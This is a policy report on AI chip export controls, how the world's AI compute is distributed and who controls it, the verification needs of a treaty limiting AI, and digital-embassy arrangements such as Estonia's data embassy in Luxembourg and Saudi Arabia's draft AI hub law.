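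Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that on 31 May the US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if that company is outside China.

Neither change stopped Chinese companies from renting chips. Since 2009, BIS had taken the view that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not legally have bought.

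The November rule narrows that gap. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the administration issued it on the day President Trump left for a trip that included meeting Xi Jinping in China. Since the rule took effect on 19 November, anyone supplying advanced chips, anywhere in the world, has needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in, or with a parent in, China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

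"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, at one site or across linked sites. This threshold is less than a fifth of the 4,096 H100s Sarvam received. The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive, and sites that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The official reason is a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass the chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). According to Morrison Foerster, qualifying American companies, and subsidiaries with an American parent, do not need these licences, though their suppliers must report the sales.

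The Trump administration rejected the Biden caps but kept the advantage they gave American companies, which can fill a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia with new chips more easily than local companies can. The easiest way for either government to get more chips on its territory is therefore to let a foreign company own them.

The rule came during a scandal at Nvidia. Huang resigned on 12 November amid scrutiny that included Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. American investigators are examining whether Megaspeed helped customers get around export controls, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang ten days later, and its own investigation continues, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

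### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021 and has few alternatives to American AI chips. In 2025, after the United States pressed it to stop these chips from reaching China, it introduced its own controls on their movement.

Four days before the American rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres. Companies planning a site would have to disclose its operator, its location and how many AI chips they would bring in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). After the rule came out, Johari said operators should comply with it. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) adds that the government would inform all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington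 had explained the requirements.

Officials then found that they could not tell who had the chips. Johari told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia's chips, because it lacked proper customer records, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). This is a problem for any treaty that relies on states to declare their own chips, because a government can cooperate fully and still not know which chips are on its territory.

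According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that he accepted American conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia, because "we have no other choice" if the country wants to develop its electronics industry. But he refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He was talking about chip factories, not data centres, so it is unclear whether he would as firmly oppose restrictions on Chinese customers who rent computing power.

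Singapore's government was more guarded, calling the country a "trusted international business hub" and saying it was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

### Whether sellers stand in the way of pooling

Huang's advice that every country should build its own AI seems to suggest that Nvidia would oppose sharing, which could reduce its sales. Suppose ten countries each buy 20,000 chips and use them half the time. If they shared one site and kept its chips busy 80% of the time, they could do the same work with 125,000 chips, 75,000 fewer than they would buy separately.

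At present, though, Nvidia could probably sell those 75,000 chips to other buyers. Kress said on 1 December that demand for the company's AI equipment still exceeded supply, even with the new export controls, according to EconoTimes. A shortage makes any one group of customers less important. Nvidia would have more reason to fight pooling if the AI boom ended and it needed governments to replace its commercial buyers.

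The companies' behaviour so far suggests that they care more about how many chips they sell than about where the chips go. AMD supplies shared machines in Finland and France. Nvidia campaigned against the Diffusion Framework because the framework limited sales. It has also opposed remote shut-off, and in August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches and should not, because hackers could use them. Nvidia is therefore likely to object more to Plan A's kill switches than to its sites in Canada and Mongolia. MIRI's proposed ban on large training runs would probably meet the strongest resistance, since training is one of the main reasons to buy chips in bulk.

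The deals create opponents of relocation, but mostly in the buyers' countries. Deutsche Telekom cannot move its Munich site, which has a power connection and German customers. Korean companies want chips near their factories, and local governments want the taxes and jobs. The buildings also last much longer than the chips inside them. These groups would lose something if the next generation of chips went abroad, even if Nvidia sold just as many. Nvidia's sovereign AI campaign has helped to bring such projects together and supplied a patriotic argument for them.

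The same groups have less reason to oppose sharing. Telekom could earn money by selling the Polish government guaranteed computing hours in Munich. Their response to inspection is harder to predict, because an operator might accept it as part of doing business while its customers objected.

### Whether export limits push states to build at home

The dates suggest that American limits alone do not explain the national programmes. India approved its AI Mission ten months before the Diffusion Framework, and Huang gave his Dubai speech eleven months before it. The EU announced its gigafactories in February 2025, a month after the framework, but it was already building AI factories. It was also responding to large American investments and to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a surprisingly capable low-cost model.

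A cap on a country's chip imports also gives it a practical reason to use sites abroad, whatever its preferences, at least while it trusts the host. Under the framework, Poland could not have imported chips freely, but Polish companies could still have rented them in Germany. If the caps had lasted, they might have pushed the smaller EU states towards regional sharing.

There is better evidence that export limits make governments want alternatives that Washington cannot withhold, and China is the clearest case. American controls since 2022 have given its government a strong reason to support Chinese chipmakers, and in 2025 it told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. Huang said in May 2025 that the controls had failed because they had encouraged Chinese competitors. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and China was pursuing self-reliance in chips well before 2022,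 but the controls have surely made that policy easier to justify.

Philippe and others in Europe reacted similarly to the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026, objecting to relying on foreign models as well as foreign computing power.

Malaysia, by contrast, has no advanced AI chips of its own and responded to American limits by complying and keeping better records. So the effect of a limit seems to depend heavily on whether the state has another supplier or could realistically become one. Most countries today have neither option unless they turn to Chinese chips. The Commerce Department tried to discourage that too, warning in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export rules.

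### American leverage over sites and inspections

Dependence on American chips may make international control easier. A state that must keep buying from Nvidia or AMD will find it hard to refuse conditions on the sales, and the United States government has already attached several kinds of conditions that a treaty would need.

Since October 2024, data centres abroad have been able to apply to the United States for standing approval to receive advanced chips, so that their suppliers don't need a licence for each shipment. In return, the operator must agree to on-site reviews by American officials. The Diffusion Framework offered higher caps on chip imports to governments that signed security agreements. In Malaysia, American pressure helped produce a proposed register of operators, locations and chip numbers, which covers much of what an inspector would ask for first.

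The US government can also influence where AI compute is located. American export law still applies to a chip after its first sale, so an owner may need permission to send it from one foreign country to another. The November rule restored licence requirements for several groups of countries that the US government considers risky, including one that contains Mongolia. Under Plan A, American companies would therefore need US licences to supply their Mongolian data centres with chips.

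A neutral site that served both sides would also need permission. If a data centre in Switzerland used American chips and rented more than about 760 H100s to Chinese companies, its suppliers would need a licence from the US government. The mutually verified data centre might stay below that threshold, since it could need only a few dozen chips, but a larger shared site would exceed it. The United States could therefore prevent a shared site from opening, or make one possible by changing its licensing rules.

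This leverage applies mainly to future purchases, and it is weakest over China and the United States, where a treaty would most need it. China has its own chipmakers, and the United States cannot use export controls to make itself accept inspectors. Heavy use of the leverage would also give other countries more reason to buy from Huawei once its chips are good and plentiful enough.

The purpose of the inspections would also have to change. American officials currently want to know whether chips have gone to China or serve Chinese customers, which requires customer lists and a count of the chips. Treaty inspectors would want to know whether anyone, including an American company, was training a forbidden model, so they would also need evidence of what the chips computed. A government might accept American checks to get chips but refuse treaty inspections unless American data centres faced them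 too, and Kratsios gave little sign in his New Delhi speech that they would.

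## How much compute national programmes hold and who controls it

India's and the European Union's public AI programmes together run roughly 0.15% of the world's AI compute. Five American companies own about 70%, and some of their data centres are in countries that want more control over their own AI. A national programme can be large enough to concern the inspectors of an international agreement even if it is too small to change who leads in AI.

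### Who operates data centres outside the United States

The most detailed evidence on operators comes from a review of 775 data centre projects by Richardson and colleagues. Their search, which ended in the third quarter of 2024, covered 193 countries and found projects in 123. For each country, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about "sovereign compute projects", then checked the news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. The projects, some only planned, had a combined value of $360 billion.

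The researchers counted projects both with equal weight and in proportion to their reported investment. In the second count, a $1 billion site counted ten times as much as a $100 million one.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
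| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these made up almost half of the total value, so they were much larger than average. In 26 countries, American companies ran all of the project value that had an identified operator, and Chinese companies did so in eight. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa each had over $10 billion of projects with no known American or Chinese operator.

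The unidentified operators make these shares very uncertain. Many of their projects were still being planned and may not have chosen an operator. If all the projects without a known operator eventually chose a domestic company, domestic operators would have 47% of the value, nearly as much as American companies. If they instead followed the pattern of projects with known operators, American companies would have about 75%.

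The paper also puts the foreign-operated share at about 53%, which seems slightly too high because it includes Chinese companies working in China. Chinese companies had only 1% of the value outside China, so the foreign share is closer to 49%.

### What investment can show about compute

Richardson and colleagues measured projects by investment because few publish their number of chips. Investment is a reasonable guide to which sites are large, especially for AI, because chips and other computing equipment make up most of an AI data centre's cost and sell for similar prices worldwide. It is less reliable for ordinary data centres, where a billion dollars may buy a lot of storage and very few AI chips.

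Even among AI sites, the same money can buy different amounts of compute. Epoch AI puts Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, or $79,000 each. Measuring the sites by investment would therefore overstate the size of Huawei's relative to Amazon's by almost 60%.

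The announced investment also may not all be spent. About 12% of the projects had reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks, including 25% of those in France and 10% of those in India. The review is therefore better evidence that American operators dominate the large projects than of their exact share of the chips.

### Control by territory, owner and chip designer

Newer estimates count chips directly. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page last updated in November 2026, uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and about 18% in all other countries combined.

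Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This figure measures ownership rather than location or use. The five companies also build outside the United States, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies.

The Oxford study by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu counted the hubs where large cloud companies rent out AI chips. American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The count does not measure the hubs' size, but it supports the review's finding that few countries have a large cloud provider of their own.

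Chip design is the most concentrated of all. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed the large majority of the world's AI compute, and all but Huawei are American. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, about a third of the country's total. That implies a total of around 2 million, or 10% of the world's compute, which agrees with the estimate from customs records.

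### How far American law might reach

Richardson and colleagues combined location and operator to estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim jurisdiction over. They started with a market research firm's figure that 54% of data centre capacity is in the United States, and then added the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The result is 76%, or 80% with the review's figure for AI projects. However, the 54% covers large data centres of all kinds, and AI chips are more concentrated in the United States. According to Epoch AI's newer figures, 72% of AI compute is in the United States and 18% is outside both the United States and China. If American companies run 56% of that 18%, the same share they ran of the AI projects by value, the American total rises to about 82%. About 8% of the world's AI compute would then be outside both countries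 and run by non-American operators.

An agreement that bound the American and Chinese governments, and through them their companies, could therefore cover about nine-tenths of AI compute before any other country joined. Inspectors would still need permission to enter an American company's site in Spain, for example. But the company could keep records and report on its customers even if the Spanish government opposed the agreement, unless Spanish or EU law forbade it.

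The same reach worries governments that use American operators. In June 2025, a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that the US government would never obtain French citizens' data from Microsoft without French consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened and that Microsoft resisted requests it considered unfounded.

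His answer followed from the CLOUD Act, which covers only the disclosure of data but applies wherever the servers are. A government might therefore want a domestic operator as well as a domestic site.

### The world's stock of AI chips

The size of the national programmes is easiest to judge against the world's total AI compute. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

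The total tripled in 2025, so companies must have sold about 13 million of the 20 million that year. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, companies would sell about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to roughly 50 million by the end of the year. This projection doesn't account for retired chips.

Epoch AI and the EU define an H100-equivalent differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips only by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which makes Nvidia's B200 worth about 2.3 H100s, compared with about three under the EU's formula. If the gigafactories used B200s, their planned 600,000 H100-equivalents would be about 450,000 by Epoch AI's measure. Europe's share therefore looks somewhat larger with the EU's numbers than it would with Epoch AI's measure.

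### Europe's and India's shares

Four large machines in Europe's public programme have a total of about 35,000 H100-equivalents. JUPITER has about 24,000, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain have roughly 9,000 between them, and LUMI, whose chips are older, has about 2,300.

Smaller and newer machines would raise this figure. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) describes a planned network of 19 AI factories with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, or 475,000 at most. Even JUPITER, the most powerful of them, has slightly fewer than 25,000, so the actual total must be far lower.

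India had onboarded 38,231 chips by March 2026. In the first round, 77% of the chips were H100s or H200s. If the same share applies to the total and each of these chips counts as one H100-equivalent, India would have about 29,000 H100-equivalents if the other chips are counted as zero, and 38,000 if they average one each. This report uses the higher figure, although some of the chips may not be running yet.

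The best guide to how many chips India plans to have is the official figure of 62,000, about 24,000 more than the number onboarded. If all the additional chips were as fast as Nvidia's B300s, which count as about 2.3 H100s each, they would add 55,000 H100-equivalents.

The planned capacity will arrive in a much larger market. The first gigafactories could open as late as 2028. Even if chip sales stayed at 33 million a year after 2026, the world total would reach about 120 million chips by the end of 2028.

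| Programme capacity | H100-equivalents | Share of 50 million (end of 2026) | Share of 120 million (end of 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed: four European supercomputers | 35,000 | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| Installed or onboarded: India | 38,000 | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| Planned: seven gigafactories at opening | 220,000 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Planned: the same gigafactories after expansion | 600,000 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
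| Planned: India's additional chips | 55,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Everything above, with gigafactories expanded | 728,000 | 1.5% | 0.6% |

Plan A would leave about 1.5% of existing chips untracked. India and the EU now have about a tenth of that capacity. Their full plans would match the 1.5% if every chip were in place by the end of 2026. By 2028, the same chips would be at most 0.6% of the world total, and less if sales kept growing.

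These shares cover only public programmes, which are a small part of the compute in each place. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025 that would have been about a million H100-equivalents, nearly 30 times as many as in the four supercomputers. The forecast projects that Europe's share will rise to 8% in 2028 and fall to just above 5% in 2031. India's private plans are also far bigger than its mission, with three announced projects of between one and three gigawatts.

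### Europe and one site in Indiana

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper that calls for democracies to cooperate on AI infrastructure, puts the EU's share below 5%. According to the paper, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

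New Carlisle had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, half of what a 5% share would give Europe. Both claims could still be right, because Europe has many small sites and others that are unreported. Public lists of AI clusters miss most of the world's chips. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for example, covers only 10–20% of global capacity. The comparison with New Carlisle is therefore better evidence that Europe lacks very large sites than of how much compute Europe has in total.

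The gigafactories would only partly close this gap. At opening, all seven together would have less than half the compute New Carlisle had in 2025, and even after expansion they would have less than its later total of 700,000 H100-equivalents. New Carlisle is no longer the largest site. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Inner Mongolian data centre has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about twice as many as the seven expanded gigafactories would have.

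Europe's slow pace is part of the reason. In June 2025, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Abilene was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 230,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than all seven gigafactories combined will have at opening.

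One financial model of a 100-megawatt American data centre suggests that a year's delay costs about $550 million of the site's $10 billion lifetime value, more than the site would lose if electricity prices doubled. Germany had the longest delays of the ten countries modelled. Delay also reduces a national programme's share of world compute if its number of chips is fixed. If the world total grows 2.6-fold in a year, a site planned to hold 1% of it would hold less than 0.4% if it opened a year late.

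### Why a small share means little for leadership

Companies that build leading models use far more chips than the public programmes have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in the study, used about 615,000, slightly more than all seven gigafactories would have after expansion. OpenAI's compute had quadrupled in each of the previous two years.

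A developer can concentrate its chips on a few projects, whereas the public programmes divide theirs among hundreds of users. Neither India's programme nor the EU's is likely to produce a leading model by using more compute than the American companies, though either might produce one through better methods or by specialising.

The same capacity looks more useful for running models. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve around a billion users, which is roughly one H100-equivalent for every 1,150 users. Abhishek Singh's estimate of India's needs implies a similar ratio of one chip for every 1,000 users. At OpenAI's ratio, the mission's 38,000 H100-equivalents could serve about 44 million people, and the expanded gigafactories could serve more than the EU's population.

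This is a rough guide, because newer AI agents work for hours on a single task and use much more compute per person than a chatbot did in 2025. Still, a country that mainly fears being cut off needs only enough chips to keep essential services running, which is fewer than OpenAI has.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would give a country or bloc some leverage if it could credibly threaten to take those chips offline, much as oil producers can cut supply. This may be true of the roughly 5% in Europe, because European governments could cut the power. It is much less plausible for the public programmes, because their chips mostly serve their own researchers and companies.

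### Why the same share can matter to verification

An agreement to limit AI would make small amounts of hidden compute more important. Without an agreement, a project with 1.5% of the world's compute competes with developers that have several times as much. If every declared data centre stopped training advanced models, a hidden project with that 1.5% would be the only one still training them.

The numbers are also large in absolute terms. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world total was 300,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed MIRI assumes for an H100, they could together perform 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train Grok 4, which it has listed as the largest known training run. The hidden chips could do that much work in 19 days:

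5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (3 × 10<sup>20</sup>) ≈ 1.7 million seconds

India's 38,000 H100-equivalents would need about five months, if they were all in one place and joined by fast cables, which they are not.

Whether a gap of 1.5% is small depends on what an agreement is meant to prevent. Plan A can tolerate that gap because repeating a known training run is much easier than making the discoveries that would lead to superintelligence. MIRI's draft would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which 300,000 H100s would reach in less than an hour.

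The usefulness of hidden chips also depends on how they are arranged. At New Carlisle's rate of power use, a secret site with 300,000 H100-equivalents would need about 470 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. Hidden chips would more likely be spread across hundreds of small sites with slow connections between them, which would make a large training run difficult.

Everyone will know where a gigafactory is, but it will have up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or possibly more, in one place with the fast connections that training requires. If the host government expelled the inspectors, it could start a large training run at once. An agreement therefore could not safely exempt the national programmes just because they fall within Plan A's 1.5%. An exemption would also attract companies that wanted to continue forbidden work, and the exempt sites might soon grow.

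Tracking 98.5% of chips will be difficult because nobody knows the total that precisely. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If the same is true of the estimated world total of 20 million chips at the end of 2025, the real number could have been between 13 million and 30 million. Inspectors could never confirm from sales estimates alone that only 1.5% of chips were missing, so they would need records of individual chips from the factory onwards.

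Smuggling makes compute harder to track. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China has 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is 3.3% of the 2025 world total, more than twice what Plan A would leave untracked. Many of these chips may be in ordinary data centres that Chinese officials could easily declare if China joined an agreement. Until then, investigators have to rely on indirect evidence such as trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

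## Digital embassies: computing hosted abroad under the guest state's law

Estonia keeps copies of essential government records in Luxembourg, in a room that Luxembourg's police may not enter without Estonian permission. Digital embassies like this are the strongest evidence that a state can put computing abroad and still keep authority over it. So far, governments have used them mainly to store data. No state is known to have placed a large amount of AI compute abroad on such terms, and Iranian attacks on data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 showed that legal immunity does not protect against physical attack.

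### Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg

Estonia delivers many of its public services online, and large cyberattacks in 2007 showed how much it depended on them. In June 2017, Estonia signed a treaty with Luxembourg so that it could restore its records from abroad if it lost the originals. GovInsider reports that the plan covered ten priority databases, including the treasury's information system and the registers of pensions, businesses and identity documents.

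A commercial cloud company could have stored all of this, but Luxembourg added immunity, which Patrick Houtsch, the head of its government IT centre, called "the innovative part" (Euronews, 2019). Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put the treaty before Luxembourg's parliament, contains all ten articles.

Under Articles 1 and 2, Luxembourg provides a dedicated space in a data centre, in full working condition, and Estonia pays rent. Estonia owns the servers.

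Article 3 makes the space inviolable, so Luxembourg cannot search it or seize anything in it. No Luxembourg official, whether a judge, soldier or police officer, may enter without the approval of Estonia's representative. Luxembourg may presume that approval only in a fire or other emergency that threatens safety. Article 4 requires Luxembourg to protect the space from intrusion and damage to the same standard as it protects its own state. In its notes to the bill, the government promises physical security to NATO standards.

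Articles 5 and 6 protect Estonia's equipment and data. The equipment is immune from every form of legal process, so a creditor who won a case against Estonia could not seize the servers as payment. The data count as Estonian state archives, which are also inviolable. Estonia may encrypt its traffic, and Luxembourg must treat it like a diplomatic mission's official communications. In return, Article 7 forbids Estonia from using the space for anything incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with international law.

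Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg has no clause that puts the digital embassy under Estonian law. International and EU law govern the agreement, supplemented by the law of Luxembourg. Estonia has a narrower guarantee that Luxembourg will not enforce its own law inside. According to the government's notes, the site is not legally an embassy, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it, and nobody who works there gets personal immunity. Article 8 is the part of the treaty that summaries most often get wrong. The World Economic Forum, for example, describes digital embassies as places where a state's own laws govern its data, and gives Estonia's as the first example.

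If the two governments cannot settle a dispute by negotiation, they go to arbitration. Each names one arbitrator, those two choose a third from another country, and their decision is final. Article 9 allows amendments by mutual consent.

Under Article 10, either government can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then return the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify that representative, it must protect them as it would its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears. The article does not mention war, but this rule would be important if an occupying army installed a government in Estonia that asked for the records.

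### Why a backup is easier to host than AI compute

Euronews put the amount of data in the terabytes, which would fit on a small number of hard drives. To host it, Luxembourg gave up control of a room and supplied some electricity. A large European gigafactory, by contrast, will need at least 150 megawatts for computing alone after expansion, so a host would have to commit part of its national grid's capacity.

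Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg holds copies of data, so if Luxembourg cut the power, Estonia would lose its backups but still have the originals. If a hypothetical country, Arland, kept its 20,000 chips in neighbouring Belmark, Belmark could stop Arland's AI programme by cutting the power.

A host would also be more tempted to seize AI chips than encrypted data. Luxembourg could do little with an encrypted copy of Estonia's pension register, but Belmark could wipe Arland's chips and use them for its own work.

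Encryption protects stored data better than data in use, because a processor normally has to decrypt what it works on. Confidential computing reduces this weakness by using hardware to keep decrypted data in a protected area, but Arland would then have to trust the chip's designer, which would probably be American.

A room like Estonia's could keep a country's AI models safe, because they need little storage. The larger of the two language models from India's Sarvam AI has 105 billion parameters, which take up about 210 gigabytes at two bytes each. A model with a trillion parameters would take up about two terabytes. The country would still need chips somewhere to run its models for the public or to train new ones.

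### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia has proposed applying the idea to whole data centres. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 that would let foreign governments and companies process data in the kingdom under foreign law. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that the draft mentions AI only in its title, though its phrase "advanced technologies" is broad enough to include AI.

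A hub would be a data centre or a clearly separated part of one, and the draft has three kinds.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would use it | A guest government | An approved operator and its users | Customers of an approved Saudi company |
| Who would run it | The guest government | The operator | The Saudi company |
| Whose law would apply | The guest state's | The guest state's | That of the customer's home state |
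| Main legal basis | Treaty with Saudi Arabia | Treaty, plus an agreement with the operator | Saudi approval |
| Protection after termination | As the treaty provides | As the treaty provides | 120 days or longer |

The private hub is closest to Estonia's arrangement but would go further, because the guest state's law would apply in addition to immunity. According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, the immunities could cover staff, premises, communications, data and technology, and each treaty would set the details.

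A virtual hub would not need a treaty. If a German company stored its files with an approved Saudi provider, a German court could order the provider to disclose them, and Saudi authorities would help enforce the order. Saudi Arabia would keep the right to "take action" if it reasonably considered the content harmful to itself or another state.

Saudi officials could also enter a private hub to deal with a fire or a national emergency, according to O'Connell's *KSA* (2025). The national emergency ground seems broader than any in Luxembourg's treaty, although a bilateral agreement could narrow it. The Council of Ministers could end any arrangement to protect national security, or because the two countries no longer had diplomatic relations. A guest would therefore be most likely to lose its legal protection during a serious quarrel with its host, when it would need that protection most. According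 to Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), a guest with a private or extended hub could negotiate how long its privileges would last after termination.

The consultation closed in May 2025, and the draft is still not law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. One reason may be that the kingdom found another way to get the chips it wanted. Computer Weekly reported that analysts had expected the law to help Saudi Arabia obtain advanced chips that American export controls might otherwise have blocked. Also in May 2025, the Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Framework and Nvidia agreed to send 18,000 chips to a Saudi state-owned buyer.

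### The World Economic Forum's framework

Estonia and Luxembourg wrote their treaty without a template. Monaco reached a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, but governments still have no standard terms to start from. In May 2026 the World Economic Forum published a framework meant to give them a common basis for negotiation. It is voluntary and would not replace a treaty.

The framework has five dimensions along which host and guest should build trust. The first is political commitment, since an agreement has to survive changes of government. The framework suggests that states begin with trusted allies. The second is the legal basis, which can be a treaty or a general law that the host passes for any guest. Bahrain passed a general law in 2018 and has since allowed data in its cloud centres to remain under Swiss law.

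The third dimension, data management, covers which data may go abroad and who may see them. The host's requests for access should be logged, and an independent body such as a joint commission should review the log regularly. The fourth, technical safeguards, includes encryption, separation from other customers' work and the ability to move to another site. The fifth, operating rules, includes rehearsals for power and network failures, independent audits, and protection against the host taking back capacity when its own demand rises.

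This advice is sensible, and a government could use it as a checklist. But most of it does not settle the hardest terms, such as how much notice a host must give and what it owes a guest if it cuts the guest's power.

Bain & Company, a management consultancy, collaborated on the paper and employs four of its six lead authors. The contributors also include executives from Amazon Web Services, Palantir and CoreWeave, which sell cloud services or software to governments and large companies and could profit from new embassies. That does not make the advice wrong, but the paper gives more attention to making embassies work than to whether a particular government should want one.

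Switzerland and Malaysia have both offered to act as hosts. Switzerland has the better claim to neutrality, though a large Swiss site with American chips would still need the US government's permission to serve Chinese companies. Malaysia already has a large data centre industry, but its government has had to ask the United States who was importing Nvidia's chips. A host with such poor records would struggle to assure a guest's rivals that it knew what was on its territory.

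Governments have trusted foreign hosts with research computers and copies of their records, but despite the framework and the offers, not yet with the AI systems they expect to depend on. Estonia and Monaco signed agreements to store data abroad. The World Economic Forum describes the Bahraini and Saudi models as extending to computing, but only for non-sensitive data, and it names no government that has moved a large AI cluster abroad under either model. LUMI's partners paid for AI chips in Finland, but those chips belong to a European body and are not under each partner's own law.

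### What the host could do

Belmark could stop Arland's data centre without entering it, because the site would depend on Belmark for electricity, cooling water and network connections from outside the immune area.

A treaty can forbid the host state to cut off a digital embassy. Luxembourg's treaty with Estonia requires it to keep Estonia's premises in full working condition, so Estonia could take a deliberate power cut to arbitration. Arbitration is too slow for a hospital that relies on a hosted AI model, although a backup could wait. Each side has two months to name an arbitrator, and only after three months can either side ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make any missing appointments.

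Even a lawful termination could be ruinous if the notice was short. Europe's gigafactories must open within 18 months of signing their contracts, which the EU considers a demanding schedule. With 24 months' notice, as in Luxembourg, Arland might just have time to build a replacement, but it could not build one in the 120 days that the Saudi draft guarantees to virtual hubs. A guest with a large site should therefore ask for a notice period long enough to build another.

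Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) identifies the risk that a host with a large share of another country's computing could use it as leverage in any dispute without cutting off access, because both sides would know how much it would cost to move. The paper, which received funding from Google's philanthropic arm, is about American data centres abroad, but its argument applies at least as strongly to a smaller guest state with only one foreign site.

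### The operator's home state

A private operator from another country would bring a third government's law into the arrangement. Estonia largely avoided this problem by owning its equipment and dealing directly with the Luxembourg state. An outside company would run the Saudi extended hub. If that company were American, the United States could demand data from it under the CLOUD Act, whatever Saudi Arabia had promised the guest state.

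The World Economic Forum recommends encryption because it helps against such demands if the guest alone holds the keys. Encryption does not help against an order to stop the service, and immunity from Saudi or Swiss law would not have kept Anthropic's suspended models running in June 2026.

A guest state that owned the chips and employed its own operators would be safer. It would still depend on American export licences, and might even need one to move its chips to another country if the host ended the agreement.

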